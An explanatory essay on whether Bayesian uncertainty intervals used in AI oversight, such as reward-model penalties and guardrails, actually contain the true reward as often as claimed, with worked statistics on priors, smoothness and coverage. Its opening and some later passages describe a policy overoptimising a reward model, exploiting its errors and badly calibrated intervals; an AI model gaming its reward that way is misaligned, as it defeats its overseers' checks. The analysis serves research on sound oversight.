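# Do Bayesian uncertainty estimates used in AI oversight have honest coverage?

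## What a posterior interval promises and what an overseer needs from it

People who train AI systems cannot grade every output by hand, so they train a second network, called a reward model, on human or AI judgements of which of two answers is better. The reward model then scores new answers in bulk, and the system in training (the "policy") learns to produce answers that score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reward models make mistakes, and a policy that trains against one for long enough tends to find them, so that the learned reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This is known as overoptimisation. Many oversight schemes therefore attach an error bar to the score and use it to make decisions. Someone then has to judge whether the error bars contain the true reward as often as claimed.

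Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, sketch a small case of this kind, in which ten reward models score a suspect response. Eight give it high marks and two flag it. If, for illustration, the eight give it 2 and the two give it −1, while all ten give a duller rival 1, the suspect response wins on average score, 1.4 to 1. Subtracting one standard deviation of its ten scores, 1.26, lowers it to 0.14, and it loses. If that error bar were three tenths as long, the suspect response would score about 1.02 and win again.

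Such error bars have four main uses in oversight. The first is penalising rewards, as in the example just shown, where the trainer lowers a response's score because the reward models disagree about it. Researchers have built many versions of this, but Hahami and colleagues describe the standard pipeline as still giving the policy a single score with no error bar. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, also reports that most approaches use point estimates. The second use, pessimistic reinforcement learning, applies the same idea to actions. The system learns from a fixed log of past behaviour and cannot try anything out, so it avoids actions whose value the log leaves uncertain. Working algorithms of this sort have existed for several years.

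Harm guardrails are still a proposal. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) consider a set of competing theories of the world, one of them correct. They suggest blocking an action when a sufficiently plausible theory gives it a high probability of harm. They prove bounds, run an experiment, and list the problems that must be solved before such a system is usable. The remaining use is deferral, in which the system passes a case to a person when its uncertainty is high. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, recommend deferral for safety-critical work but concede that adoption of Bayesian deep learning has been slow. Hahami and colleagues cite a 2026 method that sends hard cases to a stronger AI judge instead.

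### Credible sets and coverage

All four uses lean on Bayesian statistics, directly or by imitation. A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior, which is a probability distribution over the unknown quantity θ before any data come in, and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the data D for each possible θ. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

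A 95% credible set is a set that holds 95% of the posterior probability. The data stay fixed in this calculation and θ varies.

Coverage is defined with θ fixed and the data varying, the reverse of a posterior probability. If we repeatedly draw datasets from one true θ and compute a 95% credible set from each, the coverage at θ is the share of those sets that contain θ. Bayes' rule does not guarantee that this share is 95% at any particular θ.

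An overseer does not know which θ is the true one, so coverage at one value is little use alone. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist Coverage of Adaptive Nonparametric Bayesian Credible Sets*, write the stronger demand, honest coverage, as

$$\inf_{\theta_0 \in \Theta_0} P_{\theta_0}(\theta_0 \in C) \ge 1-\gamma$$

Here C is the set, 1 − γ is the stated level, and Θ₀ is a declared class of truths. Coverage has to reach the stated level even for the truth in Θ₀ where it is lowest. *Honest Confidence Sets in Nonparametric IV Regression and Other Ill-Posed Models* (2016) explains that the amount of data sufficient for this must not depend on the truth. A "dishonest" set also reaches its level eventually, but the amount of data it needs depends on the unknown truth.

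People often confuse calibration with coverage, but calibration is weaker. It means stated probabilities match observed frequencies on average over some population of cases, so a well-calibrated model can still be badly wrong on the tenth of those cases that matter.

### One observation, worked through

Suppose an unknown mean θ has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and we observe x, which equals θ plus normal noise with variance 1. The prior and the observation carry equal weight, so the posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance 1/2. The 95% credible interval is x/2 ± 1.96 × √0.5, or about x/2 ± 1.386.

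To find the coverage for a fixed θ, we write x = θ + z, where z is standard normal noise. The interval contains θ exactly when z lies within 2.772 of θ. This happens 99.4% of the time if θ is 0, but only 41% of the time if θ is 3, because z then has to exceed 0.228. The same algebra works for the mean of 100 observations.

| True mean | Coverage, 1 observation | Coverage, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
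| 0 | 99.4% | 95.1% |
| 1 | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 78.0% | 94.7% |
| 3 | 41.0% | 94.1% |
| 30 | about 0% | 15% |

When θ is drawn from the prior, the one-observation interval has exactly 95% coverage averaged over those draws, because the posterior puts 95% of its probability inside the interval for every possible x. About three quarters of prior draws lie within 1.13 of zero, where coverage is above 95%, and this offsets the lower coverage for the rest. An overseer should keep this prior-averaged coverage separate from coverage at a given θ, as Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) do in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*.

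Average coverage is guaranteed to match the stated level only when the prior matches the distribution of the true values. If the true values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 3 instead of the prior's 1, the same interval has an average coverage of 62%. Overseers rarely have much reason to expect a match. People choose priors over network weights largely for convenience, and the outputs under review may come from a policy that was trained against the uncertainty estimate itself.

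The misses also make harmful answers look better than they are. Suppose a harmful answer has true quality θ = −3. The prior pulls the estimate toward zero, so the lower end of the credible interval is above −3 in 59% of datasets. A scheme that uses the lower end as its cautious value will therefore usually overestimate the quality of this answer, which is the kind it is meant to catch.

More data improve the posterior interval's coverage, but not equally for every true mean. With a hundred observations, coverage rises to 94% at a true mean of 3 but is still only 15% at a true mean of 30. At any sample size, the interval will have poor coverage if the true mean is far enough from zero. Its coverage is therefore not honest over the whole number line, though it is honest for means between −1 and 1, even with one observation. The ordinary interval x ± 1.96 has 95% coverage at every θ, but it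 is 41% wider than the posterior interval from one observation.

### An interval for what?

Reward models are more complicated than a single mean, and the first complication is that several different quantities can all pass for "the reward". Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. In it, the probability that a judge prefers answer y to answer y′ is

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

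where r is the reward and σ, the sigmoid function, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training picks the r that makes the recorded choices most probable. An ensemble repeats the training several times, from different random starts or on resampled data. *RewardUQ* takes the mean of the members' scores as r and their standard deviation as u, and builds the interval from r − βu to r + βu, with a positive multiplier β. The lower end is the lower confidence bound, and pessimism means choosing by it. The spread u stands in for epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that more data or a better model could remove.

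In a Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every reward changes no preference probability, so comparisons alone cannot fix the level of r. Suppose one ensemble member scores two answers 5 and 4, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both give the first answer a 73% chance of being preferred, yet the standard deviation of each answer's reward is 2.83. *RewardUQ* defines bounds on the preference probability that combine the two answers' separate intervals. With β = 1, those bounds run from about 1% to 99.9% in this example. To counter this, the framework adds a training term that centres rewards around zero, a step *RewardUQ* calls crucial and often overlooked. An interval for the difference between two rewards avoids the problem, but a penalty on a single output uses that output's reward, which depends on the arbitrary constant.

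A future label is another possible target, and it is uncertain even when the reward difference is known. If the difference is exactly 1, 27% of judgements will still favour the lower-reward response, so a 95% set for the next judgement has to include both outcomes however much data the reward model has seen. Such noise can also hide a bad underlying estimate from someone who checks only against new observations. In the one-observation example, the 95% interval for a new observation is x/2 ± 2.40. When the true mean is 3, that interval contains the new observation 79% of the time, while the 95% interval for the mean contains the mean only 41% of the time.

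Bayesian methods for neural networks usually place the prior on the weights. Uncertainty about the weights carries over to rewards, but an overseer doesn't need an interval for any single weight. The other extreme is an interval for the whole reward function, a band that must contain the true reward at every output simultaneously. This is much harder to achieve than coverage at each output separately. If twenty outputs have independent errors and each has a 95% interval, the chance that all twenty intervals contain the true rewards is 36%. Simultaneous coverage matters because a policy that can search among many outputs can exploit a single bad interval.

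Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, use "construct drift" to mean computing uncertainty for one object and then using it to support conclusions about another. They discuss scientific machine learning, but oversight has the same problem. A trainer can test predicted preference probabilities on held-out comparisons, find them well calibrated, and then use the model's uncertainty to penalise the rewards of single outputs, even though the test did not cover those rewards.

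### Is coverage the right demand?

Melev and Kauermann (2025), in *Position: There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification*, argue that a posterior quantifies uncertainty only once someone has checked it by frequentist means, meaning by how it behaves over repeated data. Part of their argument is that the posterior solves an optimisation problem. Among all distributions over models, it minimises the expected loss on the data plus a penalty for departing from the prior. Uncertainty does not appear in that problem, so they conclude that a posterior is only a set of weights on an ensemble of models. This is the weaker half of their case, because the same distribution also follows from ordinary conditional probability, and deriving it a second way does not invalidate that derivation.

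Their other argument is harder to answer. Under the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, if the model is correct and has a fixed, finite number of parameters, the prior's influence fades as data accumulate and credible intervals approach the right coverage. The right-hand column of the table shows this for moderate truths. Modern networks rarely have more data points than parameters and usually have far fewer, so the prior keeps its influence, and nobody has clear guidance on how to choose it.

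To show how a prior can reduce coverage, Melev and Kauermann simulated 30 observations from a linear regression whose 20 coefficients were drawn from a standard normal distribution. They tried 21 priors, each with variance 2, centred at whole numbers from −10 to 10. The 90% predictive intervals never reached 90% coverage, and coverage fell to about 50% for the priors centred furthest from zero. When they used 30 further observations to set the interval width, coverage rose to 90% for priors centred between −5 and 5.

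The low coverage at the edges is the same effect that the table shows for a true mean of 3, but in twenty dimensions. The shortfall for priors centred near zero is odder, since those priors are if anything too wide, but the results average only ten runs, so chance may explain it. A Bayesian can fairly object that a prior centred at 10 is absurd for coefficients that lie around zero, but this assumes that somebody can recognise an absurd prior, which is often possible for a regression coefficient and mostly isn't for the weights of a large network.

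The best Bayesian reply is to accept the simulation but reject coverage as the standard. Coverage describes a procedure before the data arrive, while an overseer has to act on the data in hand. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a deliberately silly procedure. It draws two observations from a continuous population and, if the first is larger, reports the whole number line as the interval for the mean. Otherwise it reports an empty interval. The procedure has exactly 50% coverage whatever the mean is, but it is useless because anyone who sees the result knows for certain whether the interval contains the mean. The paper also quotes Jerzy Neyman, who invented confidence intervals. On whether the stated probability applies to the particular interval in hand, Neyman wrote, "The answer is obviously in the negative."

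Snell and Griffiths (2025) write in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* that frequentist risk suits someone who knows the truth but not the data, whereas in practice we have the data and don't know the truth. A credible interval is instead conditioned on the observed data. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) defends the Bayesian view but acknowledges that the 95% in a 95% credible interval is subjective, because it depends on the prior.

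In January 2024, Papamarkou and colleagues described two chat assistants that gave a chemical formula the wrong name, one with 100% stated confidence and the other with 90%. They argued that Bayesian deep learning could curb such errors. They added that it can handle dependent data, whereas conformal prediction, the main frequentist rival, sets interval widths from held-out cases and has to assume that those cases and the new ones are interchangeable. This is a good case for wanting uncertainty estimates, but it does not show that the available ones are reliable. They also named computing the posterior and specifying the prior as two main challenges.

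Morey and colleagues are right that coverage is not enough, but that does not mean an overseer can do without it. Snell and Griffiths give the reason when they note that the worst average risk over all possible priors equals the worst risk over all possible truths. If the risk is the probability that a set misses the truth, then requiring at least 95% coverage on average under every prior is the same as requiring at least 95% coverage at every truth. A Bayesian who distrusts the prior and wants protection against every alternative is therefore asking for honest coverage.

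The complaint about repeated datasets still has some merit. An overseer typically trains one reward model on one dataset and then applies it to a great many outputs, so an unlucky dataset harms all of those decisions at once. One measure that Melev and Kauermann propose suits this situation well. It is the share of training datasets for which coverage on new cases reaches the stated level. They acknowledge that it is hard to compute and that frequentist methods also have problems. Retraining a large model many times to see how its estimates vary usually takes too much compute, and in a second simulation, where the fitted model lacked an important variable, even their corrected intervals fell short of the stated coverage.

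Some statisticians use both approaches. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) criticizes Bayesian neural networks because they "rely on many unverifiable and/or incorrect assumptions to provide coverage", but still uses the posterior to rank possible outcomes, with held-out data determining how many to include in the prediction set. For models with infinitely many parameters, where no general theorem guarantees coverage, *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) quotes the advice that anyone who wants coverage must compute it.

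An overseer can start with the method used for the table, choosing true values to which the prior gives little weight, especially bad ones, simulating data from each, and counting how often the interval contains the true value. If the prior is at fault, coverage will drop as the true values get farther from the prior's centre, and nearly all the intervals that miss will fall on the side closer to that centre.

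## Checking the prior when its smoothness is fixed in advance

With enough data, a small model's coverage becomes accurate even if its prior is badly placed. In the one-mean example, coverage at a true mean of 30 reaches 94% after 10,000 observations. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem generalises this result, but it requires far more observations than parameters. In larger models, a prior that is too smooth can drive coverage toward zero as data accumulate.

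### When the data outweigh the prior

The theorem's name apparently comes from the statistician Lucien Le Cam, according to Fischer (2025), in *Early Highlights in the History of the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*. Suppose n independent observations come from a model with d unknowns, whose true values are θ₀. Let θ̂ be the maximum likelihood estimate, the value that makes the data most probable. Then, as n grows,

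$$\sup_B \Big|\, \Pi(\theta \in B \mid X_1,\dots,X_n) - N\big(\hat\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{n} I(\theta_0)^{-1}\big)(B) \Big| \to 0$$

in probability. Here Π is the posterior, B ranges over all regions, and I(θ₀), the Fisher information, measures how sharply one observation distinguishes nearby values of θ. The posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the estimate, and the prior drops out.

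The usual conditions are that d stays fixed, the likelihood is correct and varies smoothly with θ, different values of θ give different distributions of data, and the Fisher information is invertible. The prior needs only a continuous, positive density around θ₀.

Credible and confidence sets then agree because the same normal distribution describes both how the posterior spreads around θ̂ and how θ̂ varies around θ₀ over repeated datasets. If 95% of the posterior lies within a distance r of θ̂, then θ̂ lies within r of θ₀ in about 95% of datasets, so the set contains θ₀ in those datasets. In the one-mean example, the prior shifts the estimate by about θ/n and the standard deviation is about 1/√n. The shift is about θ/√n standard deviations, which goes to zero as n grows for any fixed θ.

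A network with more weights than data points violates several of these conditions. Swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function, so different weights can give the same distribution of data. If each data point constrains one output, a network with d weights and n data points has at least d − n directions in which a small change to the weights has no first-order effect on the fitted outputs. The prior still largely determines the posterior in those directions.

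Some versions of the theorem let d grow with n, but slowly. Katsevich (2023), in *Improved dimension dependence in the Bernstein-von Mises Theorem*, shows that n much larger than d² is enough for generalised linear models, up to a coefficient that depends on the model. The best earlier condition required n much larger than d³. A Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of 4,096 fixed features is a generalised linear model, and meeting the d² condition would take many more than 17 million comparisons. For a network with a billion weights, d² would be 10¹⁸, and the result doesn't cover full networks because they are not generalised linear models. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so coverage may still hold when n is smaller. Castillo (2024), in *Bayesian nonparametric statistics*, writes that guarantees for using credible regions as confidence regions are often lacking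 or limited in complex models.

### A function with infinitely many unknowns

Poorly determined weights would not matter if the reward function itself had good coverage. Statisticians study that question in a model simple enough to solve by hand. Write an unknown function as a sum of waves of increasing frequency, and let θᵢ be the height of the i-th wave. The data are noisy readings of the heights,

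$$X_i = \theta_i + \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt n}, \qquad i = 1, 2, 3, \dots$$

where the Zᵢ are independent standard normal noise and n acts as the sample size. The prior makes the heights independent, with

$$\theta_i \sim N(0,\ i^{-1-2a}).$$

A larger a makes the prior smoother by giving less weight to fine detail. The truth has smoothness b if its heights shrink about as fast as i^(−1/2−b). A prior oversmooths if a > b and undersmooths if a < b. In a reward model, fine detail would mean sharp differences in true reward between similar outputs.

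Each coordinate repeats the one-mean example with a different prior variance, so the posterior is

$$\theta_i \mid X \sim N\!\left(\frac{n}{n+i^{1+2a}}\,X_i,\ \ \frac{1}{n+i^{1+2a}}\right).$$

The factor multiplying Xᵢ falls from near 1 at low frequencies to near 0 at high ones, with the transition around frequency I = n^(1/(1+2a)). The data therefore determine the estimate below I, while well above I the estimate is close to zero whatever the data.

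The average error of the posterior mean over repeated datasets is its bias. In coordinate i, this is θᵢ times i^(1+2a)/(n + i^(1+2a)), with a minus sign. Adding the squares gives

$$\text{bias}^2 = \sum_i \theta_i^2\left(\frac{i^{1+2a}}{n+i^{1+2a}}\right)^2 \asymp \sum_{i>I}\theta_i^2 \asymp I^{-2b} = n^{-2b/(1+2a)},$$

where ≍ means "of the same order, up to constants". The missing high frequencies account for most of it. This holds for b below 1 + 2a. For larger b the slight shrinkage of the low frequencies takes over, and the squared bias is of order 1/n².

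The credible set is a ball around the posterior mean, with distance measured as the root of the summed squared differences. Its squared radius is close to the sum of the posterior variances. About I coordinates contribute roughly 1/n each, and the rest add a similar amount in total:

$$r^2 \asymp \sum_i \frac{1}{n+i^{1+2a}} \asymp \frac{I}{n} = n^{-2a/(1+2a)}.$$

The bias divided by the radius is therefore of order n^((a−b)/(1+2a)). If a exceeds b, this ratio grows without limit as n increases, so the center of the ball ends up many radii from the truth and coverage tends to 0.

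If a is below b, the bias becomes negligible and only noise in the posterior mean remains. The total variance of that noise across coordinates approaches a fraction 2a/(1+2a) of the total posterior variance, or one half when a = 1/2. Because so many coordinates contribute, the squared error varies little between datasets relative to its size. It therefore settles well below the ball's squared radius, and coverage tends to 100% rather than the stated 95%.

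For a = 2 and b = 1, the bias exceeds the radius by a factor of order n^(1/5), which is 10 at n = 100,000. The ratio also depends on constants, so the table gives the actual bias and 95% radius for a truth with b = 1, whose heights are i^(−3/2).

| n | Bias, a = 2 | Radius, a = 2 | Bias, a = 1/2 | Radius, a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.158 | 0.092 | 0.022 | 0.248 |
| 100,000 | 0.063 | 0.013 | 0.0022 | 0.073 |
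| 10,000,000 | 0.025 | 0.0019 | 0.00022 | 0.023 |

With the smooth prior, the bias is 1.7 times the radius in the top row, 4.7 times in the middle row and 13 times in the bottom row, and coverage is practically zero in all three. The estimate improves with more data, but the radius shrinks faster, so the reported uncertainty becomes more misleading. With the rough prior, coverage is practically 100% in every row.

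When a equals b, coverage depends on constants. If each true height is c times the prior's standard deviation for that coordinate, coverage tends to 1 when c is below 1 and to 0 when c is above 1. A prior with exactly the right smoothness can therefore still fail badly because its scale is slightly too small.

### When the truth comes from the prior

Cox (1993), in *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Nonparametric Regression*, studied how to recover a smooth curve from noisy values at evenly spaced points. Cox proved that, for almost every curve drawn from the prior, coverage falls below any positive number infinitely often as the number of points grows, even though coverage averaged over such curves is exactly 95%. In an earlier version of the paper, *An Analysis of Bayesian Inference for Non-Parametric Regression*, Cox (1986) described the hoped-for agreement between coverage and the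 95% level as "false in about the worst possible way".

Cox's theorem is consistent with 95% average coverage because the average is over many truths at one sample size, while the theorem concerns one truth across all sample sizes. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, worked out how this happens in the sequence model by comparing the posterior distribution of the squared error with its distribution over repeated data. The posterior variance of the squared error has one part from noise in the data and another from the bias. Once the truth is fixed, the bias is a nonrandom offset. This offset drifts as n grows, and for almost every truth drawn from the prior, it eventually reaches any given number of standard deviations in either direction.

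Freedman also proved that the posterior mean converges to the truth for every function with finite total squared height, so an accurate estimate is no evidence that its error bar is right. He notes that most of the difficulties appear with only about √n coordinates, not just with infinitely many, and extends the warning to finite models with many parameters.

At realistic sample sizes, this should not much worry someone whose prior matches the truth. For a = 1/2, Freedman's variance formulas imply that at any one large n, about 62% of truths drawn from the prior have coverage above 95%, and only about one in 1,000 has coverage below 72%. Cox's proof shows that the largest offsets grow like the square root of log log n, which is only 1.7 at a billion observations, so reaching very low coverage this way would take an unrealistic amount of data.

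Knapik, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2011), in *Bayesian inverse problems with Gaussian priors*, considered Cox's conclusion misleading when taken by itself, because coverage depends on the truth and the prior together. They defined θ as having smoothness b when the sum of i^(2b)θᵢ² is finite. Draws from a prior of smoothness a then have every smoothness below a but not a itself, so Cox's case counts as very slight oversmoothing.

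Their theorem covers the sequence model and harder problems where only a blurred version of the function is observed. If a is below b, coverage tends to 1 uniformly over all truths of smoothness b up to a given size. In large samples this is honest coverage over that class. If a is above b, coverage tends to 0 for some fixed truths in the class, though not for all, since the class also contains much smoother functions. If a equals b, coverage tends to 1 for each fixed truth, but not uniformly, and at any sample size some truths in the class have low coverage. *Bayesian inverse problems with partial observations* (2018) later found the same split between oversmoothing and undersmoothing in a related setting.

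A 2015 commentary, *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, points out that the milder problem, Cox's and Freedman's mismatch, disappears if the credibility level tends to 1 as data accumulate. Real oversmoothing is much harder to fix this way. With a = 2 and n = 100,000 in the table, going from a 95% to a 99.99% ball raises the radius only from 0.013 to about 0.018, still well below the bias of 0.063.

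### Undersmoothing and its price

Knapik and colleagues conclude that a prior slightly rougher than the truth may be preferable. Its credible balls are larger than a ball around the same estimate with exactly 95% coverage, but only by a constant factor. However, the estimate itself is less accurate. For a truth with b = 1, the best achievable error is of order n^(−1/3), while the prior with a = 1/2 gives a radius of order n^(−1/4). At n = 1,000,000, the ball is therefore about 3.2 times wider than the best rate allows, up to constants. An overseer who subtracts such a radius from every reward would be safe but would reject many good outputs.

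The prior must be even rougher when the target is the function's value at a single point, as when a trainer wants an interval for the reward of one output. The missing waves can all add up at that point, giving a bias of order I^(1/2−b), while the posterior standard deviation there is of order I^(−a). Coverage then requires a < b − 1/2 instead of a < b.

Knapik and colleagues illustrated the difference by recovering a function with b = 1 from noisy readings of its integral. At n = 1,000, bands from a prior with a = 1 contained the true curve in almost all the plotted examples, while bands from a prior with a = 5 were much too narrow. At n = 100 million, the band for a = 1 missed the curve near a bump, although the band for a = 1/2 contained it. The band for a = 5 was so narrow that it looked like a single line, and it still missed the bump. A narrow region where a reward model is badly wrong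 would be a bump of this kind.

A less drastic repair is to keep the smooth prior and enlarge its variance as n grows. Knapik and colleagues show that multiplying the prior's standard deviations by n^((a−b)/(1+2b)) restores the best rate at which error shrinks, and that a somewhat faster increase makes coverage tend to 1. For a = 2 and b = 1 the multiplier is n^(1/3), or about 46 at n = 100,000, which is a large correction to a prior that may have looked reasonable. Rescaling can also make a rough prior behave more smoothly, but only somewhat.

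Both repairs depend on b, which nobody knows. Szabó and colleagues consider undersmoothing unattractive for this reason and because it loses accuracy. In practice, people often estimate the smoothness from the data, which creates its own coverage problems.

### Averages and weaker norms

Some features of a function are much easier to cover than the function itself. One example is a weighted sum of the heights whose weights shrink like i^(−1/2−q), as they do for many broad averages. The bias from the missing high frequencies is then of order n^(−(b+q)/(1+2a)), while the standard deviation is of order n^(−1/2). When a is below b + q − 1/2, the bias is negligible and the interval has exactly the stated coverage in large samples. With b = 1 and q = 2, even the prior with a = 2 meets this condition. The average true reward over a wide range of outputs might therefore have a trustworthy interval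 even when the rewards of individual outputs do not.

Castillo and Nickl (2013), in *Nonparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorems in Gaussian white noise*, extended this to many smooth features at once. They proved a version of the Bernstein–von Mises theorem for the whole function, using a weaker norm that divides the squared error in coordinate i by slightly more than i, so fine detail counts for less. A 95% credible ball in that norm has exactly 95% coverage in the limit, and so do intervals for smooth linear features and for some nonlinear ones, such as the function's total squared height.

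A ball in the weaker norm barely restricts fine detail, so it can contain functions very far from the truth in the ordinary distance. Castillo and Nickl therefore keep only the functions whose smoothness meets a bound taken from the posterior. The remaining set has nearly the best possible width. Their follow-up, *On the Bernstein-von Mises phenomenon for nonparametric Bayes procedures* (2013), adds norms that bound the errors at each scale of detail separately.

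Szabó and colleagues say this elegant construction avoids the trade-off between bias and variance that people face when using nonparametric posteriors in practice. Nickl (2015), in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, replies that practitioners may prefer the new sets because they can discard 5% of the posterior draws and keep the rest, without choosing an inflation factor. In simulations by Kolyan Ray that Nickl reproduces, with n = 1,000, the ordinary and weaker balls look almost the same when plotted.

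For oversight, the objection seems right. Castillo and Nickl's conditions require each true height to be at most a constant multiple of the prior's standard deviation for that coordinate, which rules out oversmoothing. Using the weaker norm lowers a rough prior's excessive coverage to the stated 95%, but when a = 2 and b = 1, the bias still exceeds the radius by a factor of about n^(1/5), ignoring logarithmic factors. Nickl also notes that a ball can contain the true function even if the plotted band misses it over a short interval. The ball's coverage can therefore be relied on for an average over outputs, but not for the reward of the one output that a policy has found.

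To check a prior of fixed smoothness, an overseer can simulate data from true functions with more fine detail than the prior favours, then refit the model at several sample sizes. If the prior is too smooth, the true error and the reported radius of the credible set will both shrink as the sample grows, but the error will shrink more slowly. The misses will cluster around sharp local features. If the prior is too rough, coverage will be near 100% and the credible sets will shrink slowly.

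## Checking a prior that was tuned on the data

People tune the prior on the data because they don't know the true smoothness. Someone training a reward model with weight decay, a penalty on large weights that acts like a normal prior centred at zero, usually tries several penalty strengths and keeps the one that predicts best. This tends to produce accurate estimates, but the error bars also depend on the smoothness selected this way, and they can be badly wrong even when the estimate is about as good as possible.

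### How the tuning works

Empirical Bayes is the standard statistical version. In the sequence model, the reading Xᵢ is the height θᵢ of wave i plus noise of variance 1/n, and the prior gives θᵢ variance i^(−1−2a). Averaged over that prior, Xᵢ is normal with variance i^(−1−2a) + 1/n. The marginal likelihood of a is the probability density of all the readings under these averaged distributions. Its logarithm, up to a constant, is

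$$\ell_n(a) = -\frac12\sum_{i}\left[\log\!\Big(1+\frac{n}{i^{1+2a}}\Big) - \frac{n^2}{i^{1+2a}+n}\,X_i^2\right].$$

Lowering a makes the prior rougher and increases both terms in the brackets. The logarithm term lowers the quantity being maximised and the squared readings raise it, so the maximum falls where the prior's variances roughly match the sizes of the observed heights. The analyst then computes the posterior as if a had been fixed at this maximising value, â, from the start.

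A stricter Bayesian would put a prior on a and average over it, which is called hierarchical Bayes. This does not avoid the problems below. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Rejoinder to discussions of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"*, prove the same coverage guarantee for hierarchical Bayes as for tuning a on the data, and note that hierarchical credible sets also fail to cover some truths.

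The error of the tuned posterior mean shrinks at nearly the best possible rate, however smooth the truth is. Statisticians call such an estimator adaptive.

### Why an honest set cannot shrink to match

Mark Low proved in 1997 that no method, Bayesian or otherwise, can produce bands, which must contain the function at every point, that adapt by being narrow for smooth truths and wide for rough ones while keeping honest coverage throughout. This holds even if there are only two candidate levels of smoothness. Low and Zongming Ma restate the result in *Discussion of "Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets"* (*Annals of Statistics*). Robins and van der Vaart (2006) explain in *Adaptive nonparametric confidence sets* that an adaptive estimator gets close to the truth, but the statistician cannot tell how close.

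An honest adaptive set would solve a testing problem that has no solution. Suppose a set covers every function in a rough class with high probability and has radius below r whenever the truth is smooth. We could then use it to test whether the truth is the zero function, which is smooth, or a rough function more than 2r away from zero. We answer "zero" if the set contains zero and has radius below r, and "rough" otherwise. If the truth is zero, the set usually contains it and is small, so we answer correctly. If the truth is rough, the set usually contains that rough function, and a set of radius below r cannot also contain zero, so we again answer correctly. But when r is small enough, noise hides the rough function's detail and no test can reliably detect it, so no such set exists.

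A rough hand calculation gives the limit for balls. The best test adds up the squares of the first K readings and subtracts the expected noise, K/n, leaving a result that fluctuates by about √(2K)/n. A function of smoothness b can also have squared detail of order K^(−2b) beyond wave K, which the test does not measure. The fluctuation and the unmeasured detail are of the same order when K = n^(1/(2b+1/2)), so detail smaller than about n^(−b/(2b+1/2)) goes undetected. An honest ball must be at least as large as both this limit and the best estimation error for the truth in question.

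With b = 1, the detection limit is n^(−2/5), which is smaller than the best estimation error for that class, n^(−1/3), so there is some room for adaptation. The table uses Robins and van der Vaart's rates at n = 1,000,000, ignoring constants, for a ball that must cover every truth of smoothness 1 or more.

| Smoothness of the truth | Best estimation error | Smallest honest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
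| 1.5 | 0.0056 | 0.0056 |
| 2 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 4 | 0.0022 | 0.0040 |
| 10 | 0.0014 | 0.0040 |

Honest balls can therefore adapt to smoothness levels from the roughest allowed up to twice that level, but no further. Robins and van der Vaart achieve this by splitting the data, using one half to build the estimate and the other half to measure its error. Honest bands cannot adapt even over this range, because a rough function can have a single narrow bump that is hard to detect by summing squares over the whole function.

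Even for balls, the exception is hard to use. Szabó and colleagues call it "somewhat theoretical" because the analyst has to know the coarsest smoothness level and a bound on the function's size. They add that a different empirical Bayes method, which does not maximise the marginal likelihood, can achieve this limited adaptation for every truth. Robins and van der Vaart also cite Yannick Baraud's result that, in a model with n unrestricted means, an honest region cannot shrink at all if the noise variance is unknown, even if it is known to lie within a short interval.

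### A truth that misleads the tuning

The impossibility result shows that every adaptive method must fail for some function. Theorem 3.1 of Szabó and colleagues describes one for which marginal likelihood tuning fails. Its wave heights shrink steadily, like i^(−1/2−b), except in long stretches where they are zero, and these stretches get longer at higher frequencies. Each stretch ends near the frequency beyond which the readings are mostly noise at some particular sample size. At that sample size, the visible waves end in a run of zeros, so â comes out too large and the posterior wrongly treats the remaining waves as negligible.

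The estimate remains about as accurate as one could expect for smoothness b, and only the radius is too small. Along the sample sizes that match the gaps, coverage tends to 0. Enlarging the ball by any fixed factor does not help, because the later gaps are long enough that the truth still falls outside the enlarged ball.

A single gap is enough to show the effect. This example uses the earlier truth, with heights i^(−3/2) and therefore b = 1, but sets waves 6 to 100 to zero. The next table gives approximate values, with â taken as the a that maximizes the expected marginal likelihood.

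| n | Tuned smoothness â | Typical error | 95% radius | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.40 | 0.031 | 0.044 | about 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 0.0082 | 0.0058 | about 0% |
| 100,000,000 | 1.02 | 0.0024 | 0.0024 | about half |

At n = 10,000, the hidden waves above 100 have a combined size of only 0.007, far less than the radius, so missing them does no harm. At n = 1,000,000, the radius has fallen below 0.007, but the hidden waves are still too faint to affect the tuning. Their combined size now exceeds the radius, so practically every dataset gives a ball that misses the truth. A prior fixed at a = 1 would have given a radius of about 0.012 and covered the truth nearly every time. At n = 100,000,000, the waves just above 100 are clearly detectable and â drops almost to 1. It is still slightly too high, which cuts coverage to about half because coverage is sensitive to small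 differences when the prior's smoothness is close to the truth's.

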